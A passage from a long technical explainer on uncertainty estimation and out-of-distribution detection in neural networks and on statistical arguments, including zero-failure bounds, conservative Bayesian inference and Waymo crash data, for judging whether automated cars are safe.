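$$\underbrace{H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

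*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the average member entropy as a conditional entropy and the disagreement as the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. Researchers interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, picking a single member removes any doubt about which model is right, so any remaining entropy should come from chance. They interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

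Suppose an ensemble has two members and two labels, "person" and "shadow", and the object in the road is a person.

| Probability of "person", member 1 | Probability of "person", member 2 | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

When both members answer 50–50, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance. That is correct if half of many similar shapes in the training data were people, but two members with no relevant data could also answer 50–50. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that even odds can represent either complete ignorance or perfect knowledge that the outcomes are equally likely. It concludes that mutual information measures divergence between models more than ignorance.

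The formula works as intended when each member is certain of a different label. The average is again 50–50, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off.

When both members give 99% to "shadow", the entropy is 0.99 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 0.08 bit, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the ensemble lacks knowledge about this object. Adding eight more members that learned the same mistake from the same photographs would not change the result. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the disagreement score as only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, and notes that the error can be large.

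### Distorted and foreign images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. The Google researchers trained classifiers on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They then applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to images at five levels of intensity. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the classifiers' confidence still matched their accuracy.

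A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives this error in percentage points for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
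|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence after training by dividing its scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. It worked well for mild distortions and much less well for strong ones. In a separate test on advertising data, it made the probabilities worse. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on other data.

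Ensembles did best overall, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't produce the same improvement, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. But every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortions grew stronger.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs for which none of the available labels was correct. With most methods, a classifier for handwritten digits gave confident answers when given pictures of letters. In a more realistic test, they trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on DNA from those classes mixed with DNA from 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

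### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network gives some label a probability close to 100% when an input is far enough from the training data in almost any direction. The mushroom formula is a simple case of this problem, since it gave a 30-centimetre cap a probability above 99.999999% of being edible.

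These networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the whole network a patchwork of linear functions with a finite number of patches. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a patch that it never leaves. Inside that patch, the score for each label changes at a constant rate. If the score for "cat" rises by 2 with each step and the score for "dog" by 1, the gap grows by 1 per step. Ten steps after the scores were equal, the network gives "cat" a probability of 99.995%, even though it has never received an input like this one.

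Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied the pixel values of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut the values back to the permitted range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. The same network's confidence averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, which match none of its labels, compared with 95% on its own test images.

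Their remedy was to add noise images to the training data and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels for each one. Training also altered each noise image slightly to find the version on which the network was most confident. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and the AUC for telling them from familiar images rose from 0.85 to 0.98, without reducing accuracy. The remedy made no difference on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small pictures with other labels, where average confidence stayed at 76% and the AUC at about 0.85. Training on noise evidently teaches a network to recognise inputs that look nothing like its training data, but the unfamiliar things a car meets are more likely to resemble ordinary traffic.

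*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) partly solves this problem by adding an extra class to the network, whose probability provably overtakes that of all the original labels as an input moves away from the training data. This rules out the arbitrarily high confidence described in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs close to the training examples.

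### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

A density method seems to avoid these problems because it estimates how common an input is without using the classifier's labels. Bishop proposed in 1994 to train a model of the inputs and refuse to classify any input with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a generative model that can calculate an image's density exactly.

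"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports tests of Glow, a generative model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The tests measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 and images of house numbers scored 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 numbers in each image. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore have accepted house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images it was built for. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. It didn't happen when the datasets were swapped, and a model trained on house numbers rated CIFAR-10 images as less likely.

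A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect that somebody had switched the coin, because sequences with about 60 heads are far more numerous. An image can likewise have a high density and still be nothing like a typical training image. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect mostly to the average and variance of the pixel values and to the curvature of the model. They advised against using such densities to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understood them better.

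### When detection can be learned

Mathematicians have shown that some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so these failures may not all be faults of particular methods. The developer has only familiar examples, but the detector has to work for many kinds of unfamiliar input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, examines when a training procedure is sure to approach the best possible detector as the number of familiar examples grows.

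A model can't, in general, recognise unfamiliar inputs if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the familiar mushrooms have caps between 2 and 10 centimetres wide, and a species missing from the training data has caps between 8 and 15. A detector that uses only cap width has to accept or reject a 9-centimetre cap. It should accept the cap if the new species is rare and reject it if the species is common. The training data contain no information about how common the new species is, however many familiar mushrooms the developer measures.

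Detection may be impossible to learn even without any overlap. The new species' cap widths could fall into tiny gaps between the familiar widths, and any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many such arrangements. For the ordinary fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues studied, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour picture can take 256<sup>3,072</sup> values, so meeting it offers little practical reassurance.

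The most useful condition in the paper is compatibility. It applies when the familiar data can come from only a finite number of distributions, as is realistic for a developer with a few datasets. It requires that a single detector can come close to the best possible performance both on familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. Under mild assumptions, detection is learnable if and only if such a detector exists. Such a detector tends to exist when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

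Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures but also showed that detection becomes learnable if the unfamiliar inputs are always at least some minimum distance from the familiar ones. Suppose the new species' cap width always differs by more than half a centimetre from any familiar width. The detector can then accept every cap within half a centimetre of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts the new species, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar mushrooms as the examples accumulate. If the familiar widths also have a known maximum range, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

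That number can be enormous when each input has many measurements. The range from 2 to 10 centimetres contains 16 intervals of half a centimetre, and a few hundred examples would probably cover them. With ten measurements per mushroom, each with that range, there are about a trillion combinations of intervals. Practical detectors avoid this by measuring distance on a few learned features, but then the minimum distance must also hold in those features. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may have no feature that distinguishes a closed ramp from an open one.

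### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks divide unfamiliar images into "far" sets, which differ obviously from the training data, and "near" sets, which resemble it. Researchers usually set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts. The table contains recent results from two papers. *AOE* (2026) reports results for plain confidence, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

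| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | CIFAR-10 | Near sets | 0.88 | 48% |
| Plain confidence | CIFAR-10 | Far sets | 0.91 | 32% |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.92 | 37% |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.00 | 0% |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.84 | 61% |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.97 | 18% |

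The perfect score on handwritten digits is one of the strongest positive results in this field, though CLIP's very large training set probably contributed to it. Digits are not among CIFAR-10's ten labels, but CLIP may well have learned from many pictures of them, so the test doesn't establish how CLIP would perform on something also absent from its own training data. On NINCO, which consists of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same approach missed three images in five.

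How well distance scores detect unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the test set. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), a Mahalanobis score for an ImageNet network had an AUC of 0.90 on textures, compared with 0.82 for plain confidence. On photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, its AUC was only 0.64, compared with 0.88 for plain confidence. *CORE* (2026) reports a smaller reversal for a CIFAR-100 network. A nearest-neighbour score beat plain confidence on textures, 0.85 to 0.78, but was slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 0.77 against 0.79.

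*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a new score with large gains on far test sets, especially textures, but a consistent loss on a hard near set. A developer who chose a detector by its average score could therefore get worse protection in the cases that matter most. Larger and newer models haven't removed the problem. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used a multimodal language model, which processes both text and images, and reduced the share of missed far images by less than one percentage point compared with the previous method.

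Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty indicates how hard it is to choose between its labels, and the distance between features indicates whether the input looks unusual in the respects that the classifier uses. Neither directly measures whether the input is outside the training distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred but familiar photograph of a dog, and it may confidently label a zebra "horse" if it has no label for zebras. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on examples of unfamiliar images don't remove this mismatch. Their argument fits the poor results on near sets, though these indirect measures can still work well when the unfamiliar inputs are different enough.

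### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

A detector that could isolate epistemic uncertainty would flag the zebra but not the blurred dog. Researchers dispute whether any method can do this. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the leading methods and found that none separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. For most pairs of estimates, the rank correlation was at least 0.78, so the images with the highest "epistemic" scores were largely those with the highest "aleatoric" scores.

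Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias, an error that all versions of a model share. For example, ice-cream sales might rise with the temperature up to 30 degrees and then fall, while every member of an ensemble can only fit a straight line. The members will nearly agree, so the ensemble will underestimate epistemic uncertainty. It will also overestimate random variation, because it will count the members' large errors on hot days as noise. Jiménez and colleagues would allow such estimates in safety-critical decisions only if users fully understand these limits.

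*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that a model's estimates can be trustworthy for particular inputs if the model is epistemically calibrated. Roughly, this means that the spread of its estimated probabilities matches how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same prediction. But the paper also proves that a calibrated model's spread cannot include the bias. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because calibration has to be checked with data, and a developer has no data from a missing condition.

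The best evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be estimated separately comes from *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026). It uses a separate part of a network for each estimate. The epistemic part is trained on the model's avoidable errors, and the aleatoric part on lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among the people who labelled the data, while the epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data available. This is progress for familiar conditions, but the epistemic part still learns from errors that the developer can observe, so it may not respond to a condition that never appeared.

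Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be harder to separate in larger networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites findings that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow, so that the total is almost entirely aleatoric. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) have released 13 partly artificial datasets for which the correct amount of uncertainty is known, described in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. These should help to settle which methods work, at least for researchers who accept the same definitions. Wizgall and colleagues note that no definition is universally accepted.

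The disagreement over definitions has practical consequences. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. At dusk, an ordinary camera may be unable to distinguish a person from a shadow. More photographs from that camera won't help, but an infrared camera would. A developer who labelled the uncertainty "aleatoric" and stopped looking for ways to reduce it would miss that option.

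### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag some harmless inputs and miss some dangerous ones. A tram with a new advertisement on its side may look unlike anything in the training data, but a car can safely treat it like any other tram. The training data in the pneumonia study contained many asthmatic patients, so the detector would not have flagged them, yet sending them home could have killed them.

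Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Ten of the unfamiliar inputs are dangerous, and so are ten of the familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise 100 alarms and catch ten of the 20 dangerous inputs. A detector with the error rates of the CLIP-based one on NINCO would raise about 5,000 alarms, nearly all of them for familiar inputs, and catch only four or five of the dangerous inputs, which is more than 1,000 alarms for each one caught.

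If only one alarm in 1,100 is for a real danger, stopping reduces expected harm only if the accident would be more than 1,100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The detector's score doesn't account for how bad either outcome would be. A more useful alarm would combine unfamiliarity with an estimate of the possible harm, based for example on whether the object is solid and in the car's path.

### What a detector needs before it can trigger safe fail

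A detector that triggers a safe fail, such as an orderly stop, needs a far lower rate of false alarms than the benchmarks use. If it checked one image per second and rejected 5% of familiar images, it would stop a car about three times a minute. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours of driving, it could reject only about one familiar image in 3.6 million. A threshold that lenient would let through many more unfamiliar images than the benchmarks' threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. Successive images of the same street are nearly identical, so the detector is likely to repeat its mistake, which limits the benefit of requiring several alarms in a row.

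The developer also needs evidence about misses in conditions close to normal operation. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of the cases of a certain hazard, a developer needs to test it on about 300 independent examples of that hazard that were not used to set the threshold, and it must miss none of them. The result would apply only to that hazard, because a detector that reliably detects deep snow may still miss smoke.

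A warning that an input is unfamiliar must come early enough for the system to respond. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computing power of one. If each network takes 30 milliseconds and they run one after another, a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels nine metres before the software can compare their answers. Running them in parallel removes most of the delay but requires more hardware in every car.

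A detector should also not depend on the classifier it checks. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that a detector that uses only a network's output probabilities can't recognise inputs far from the data, because those probabilities look like ordinary confident predictions. A detector that uses features from the same network can fail on the same inputs as the classifier. A separate sensor that detects solid objects ahead doesn't need to identify them, so it could stop the car for a person whom every member of the ensemble had labelled a shadow.

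Finally, the system needs a response that is safer than carrying on. Detecting a hazard is of little use if the car then drives into it, as happened on the flooded road in San Antonio. Hein and colleagues suggest using redundant sensors in a car and asking a doctor to check a diagnosis. A false alarm in a hospital may take ten minutes of a doctor's time, so a detector with many false alarms can still be worth using there if the staff can keep up. The same detector could do more harm than good on a motorway, where a false alarm can cause a collision.

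## Test mileage as evidence that an automated car is safe

A company that can't be sure its cars will recognise every hazard can still drive them a long way and count the accidents. A long record without a death is evidence that deaths from any cause are rare, including causes nobody has thought of. The question is how long the record has to be.

### The zero-failure bound

If deaths occur at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. The developer chooses *n* so that a car with this rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record:

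$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

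This result is usually called "95% confidence", which means that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have completed the test miles without a death only one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the cars have a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers.

If one person dies during the same test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, a distance the fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. An 80% chance of proving that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. These calculations are based on a known, fixed human death rate, but the actual rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

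On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins. Jones's fleet would provide the evidence much sooner, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

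The formula also assumes constant conditions, unchanged software and independent miles. Miles in dry Phoenix are poor evidence about icy roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Miles are not independent when one cause affects many cars at once. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under these assumptions is certainly overoptimistic.

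### Estimating how often something new will happen

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of deaths, but a fleet also records thousands of harmless encounters. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to use such records to estimate how often something new will turn up. If engineers have sorted *N* encounters into kinds, and *N*<sub>1</sub> of those kinds occurred exactly once, then

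$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one encounter from the record at random. The probability that its kind appears nowhere else in the record is *N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*, because this happens only if that kind occurred once. If the next encounter comes from the same conditions, the probability that its kind is not yet in the record is about the same.

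Suppose 40 kinds of encounter each occurred exactly once in a record of 100,000 encounters. The estimated probability that the next encounter is of a kind missing from the record is then 40/100,000, or 0.0004. A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day should expect about 20 such encounters a day, at least until engineers add the new kinds to the record. Most will probably be harmless, like a man carrying a mattress on a bicycle. If the cars respond dangerously to one in 1,000 of them, that is one dangerous response every 50 days, but the estimate doesn't measure this fraction. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters, because someone who distinguishes mattresses from sofas will have more kinds that occurred once.

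The estimate fails when the fleet enters a new city or climate, because conditions there differ from those in the record. If the 100,000 encounters took place in a desert city and 2% of encounters in the next city involve snow, the fleet will have at least 1,000 new encounters a day, 50 times the estimate. More driving in the desert would lower the estimate without changing the number of encounters with snow. The company has to start a new record in the new city, preferably with people behind the wheel.

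Clustered events cause a similar error within one city. A blackout that switches off thousands of traffic lights adds thousands of encounters of one kind to the record. Although they all come from a single large blackout, they aren't counted as something that occurred only once, so the record seems more complete than it is.

### The limits that Littlewood and Strigini found

The difficulty of proving safety by operation is older than automated cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

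$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take a single copy of the system about 114,000 years. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can expect a million failure-free hours only if they, in effect, already expected them before the test began.

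Finding and fixing faults doesn't close such a gap, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In tests of one command-and-control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. A repair can also introduce a new fault, whose effect has no upper limit.

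Evidence other than test mileage is weaker than it seems. If all ten of a company's previous projects met their target, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting its own, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Independently written backup programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, and that description may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with testing helps, though not dramatically.

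### Using what the developer already knows

A sensible company knows something about a car's safety before putting it on the road. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible death rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this level". It then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in safety.

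Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to cars. Their developer has a confidence *θ*, before any road testing, that the car's death rate is no higher than *ε*, one-hundredth of the human rate *p*. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. In the worst case, all the remaining belief rests on a rate just above *p*, where a dangerous car is hardest to expose by driving. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

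$$c = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

If the initial confidence *θ* is 90%, *c* reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If *θ* is 10%, *c* reaches 95% after 476 million miles. A *θ* of about 50% gives nearly the same mileage as the zero-failure bound.

Fewer miles are needed because the developer is already confident. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only from 90% to 95%, and a developer who claimed 95% at the outset would need no miles. Regulators should therefore examine the grounds for the 90% at least as carefully as the mileage. The method does prevent a developer from hiding optimism in a convenient choice of distribution. It cannot support a claim of a death rate below *ε*, however far the cars drive.

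With the same 90% confidence, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that the car is almost perfectly safe, with a death rate of one in a million billion miles. A death in such a car would be nearly impossible, so if one happens, it is strong evidence that the car is dangerous. If the developer had instead been 90% sure that the rate was exactly *ε*, one death would raise the required distance about sevenfold, to about 500 million miles.

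Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many test miles a new software version needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developer is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the original 90% confidence applied only to the old version. The same figures apply when a car moves to a new city that is probably no more dangerous.

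### What Waymo's mileage establishes

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. On its data page, Waymo also reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 94%, over the roughly 220 million miles driven up to March.

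These reductions imply the approximate totals in the table. The row for deaths uses the US average for 2013 and counts one death. The ranges allow for random variation in Waymo's totals but treat the human figures as exact.

| | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 79% to 84% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% fewer |
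| Deaths | 2.9 | 1 | 99% fewer to 89% more |

Chance can no longer explain the difference in ordinary injuries. The result for serious injuries is also strong, although it depends on about three crashes. The record on deaths is consistent with either a very large improvement or none.

The death in the table was that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was then hit by another car, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. Any further death would widen the range. If this crash is excluded because the Waymo car was hit from behind, and no other death is known, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But if only crashes that were the car's fault are counted, the human rate used for comparison must also include only crashes that were the driver's fault.

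A large reduction in deaths is still likely if fatal crashes are mostly worse versions of the crashes that cause serious injuries. This assumption is reasonable for collisions at junctions, but much less so for a hazard that rarely injures anyone and is usually fatal when it does.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a new software version would take five weeks to cover 19 million miles and about ten months to cover 170 million. The release that made cars drive past school buses was worse than its predecessor in at least one respect, so 99% confidence in every update seems hard to justify. Older versions drove most of the 270 million miles, so those miles are evidence about the current software only to the extent that the older versions resembled it.

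### Peer-reviewed studies, independent checks and criticism

Researchers at Waymo have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Their later study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer at junctions.

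A study of insurance claims doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The average human driver may have an old car without modern safety equipment, so the study also compared Waymo's cars with recent cars that have driver assistance. The reductions were still 86% and 90%. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, but both benchmarks include drunk and exhausted drivers.

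The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Companies must report minor incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't, so the researchers had to judge which ones were comparable. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* says they kept only 22% of 736 reports from automated vehicles. At the published rates, Waymo would have about 64 comparable crashes over that distance and human drivers about 203. Errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the researchers would have had to overlook more than two-thirds of Waymo's comparable crashes.

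The IIHS results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The institute warned that the Austin sample was small, so the increase may be due to chance. Even so, the 68% average reduction is a poor forecast for a new city. Outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate for other companies, because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

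Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, so avoiding difficult places doesn't make the cars look safer. This largely answers the objection for past performance, but it offers little evidence that the cars would be safe in those places. Waymo also says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they don't establish how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

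### Failures that many cars share

Cars that run the same software share its faults. Suppose such a fault causes a disaster once per billion miles on average and kills 20 people each time. The expected rate is 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Yet the fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 275 million miles without a disaster, while the zero-failure bound relies on that chance being 5%.

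A developer can apply the bound to disasters instead of deaths. After 275 million miles without one, the 95% upper limit is 1.09 disasters per 100 million miles. If each could kill 20 people, the limit on deaths is about 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate. The mileage only bounds the rate of disasters, so the developer has to estimate the deaths in each one separately, for example from how many cars could fail together before the company stopped them.

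*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may not be independent. It adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. This makes the assumption about independence explicit, so an assessor can examine it. The added probability describes failures that follow one another, but a fleet also needs a model of failures that happen simultaneously in different cars.

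Waymo could reply that a shared fault is also easier to correct than human carelessness, since one update repairs every car. Such updates reduce the long-run harm from faults that first appear in minor incidents, but they can't prevent a disaster that is the first sign of a fault.

### Simulation and estimates for separate situations

Developers can test a car over far more miles in simulation than on roads. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with over 20 million driven on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. If the simulated miles had counted as road miles and nobody had died in them, the zero-failure bound would have been 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the human rate. For that bound to hold on real roads, the simulator would have to include every important hazard at its true frequency and reproduce how people and sensors behave.

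*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs of simulated traffic. It estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Such a result is a good reason to keep a program off the road, but a low crash rate from the same set-up would have been much weaker evidence of safety. The simulator gave the program the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the test left out recognition errors, as well as any event the simulated traffic couldn't produce.

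Simulation reduces uncertainty about how a car responds to a situation that engineers can describe accurately. For example, they can repeat a rare swerve by a cyclist 10,000 times. But the simulation still depends on their uncertain assumptions about how often cyclists swerve and what else happens on real streets, which only observations from those streets can correct.

Estimating a separate rate for each situation addresses a different weakness, the assumption that one rate applies everywhere. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on road images containing 24,650 labelled people, and it found 65% of them. Only 22 of the people were in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found five of them. Their method estimated the detection rate in those conditions at 25% and rated the estimate as highly uncertain. When they combined all the situations, the overall estimate was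 still 65%, but the measured uncertainty was 21 times as large as when they pooled the images from the start.

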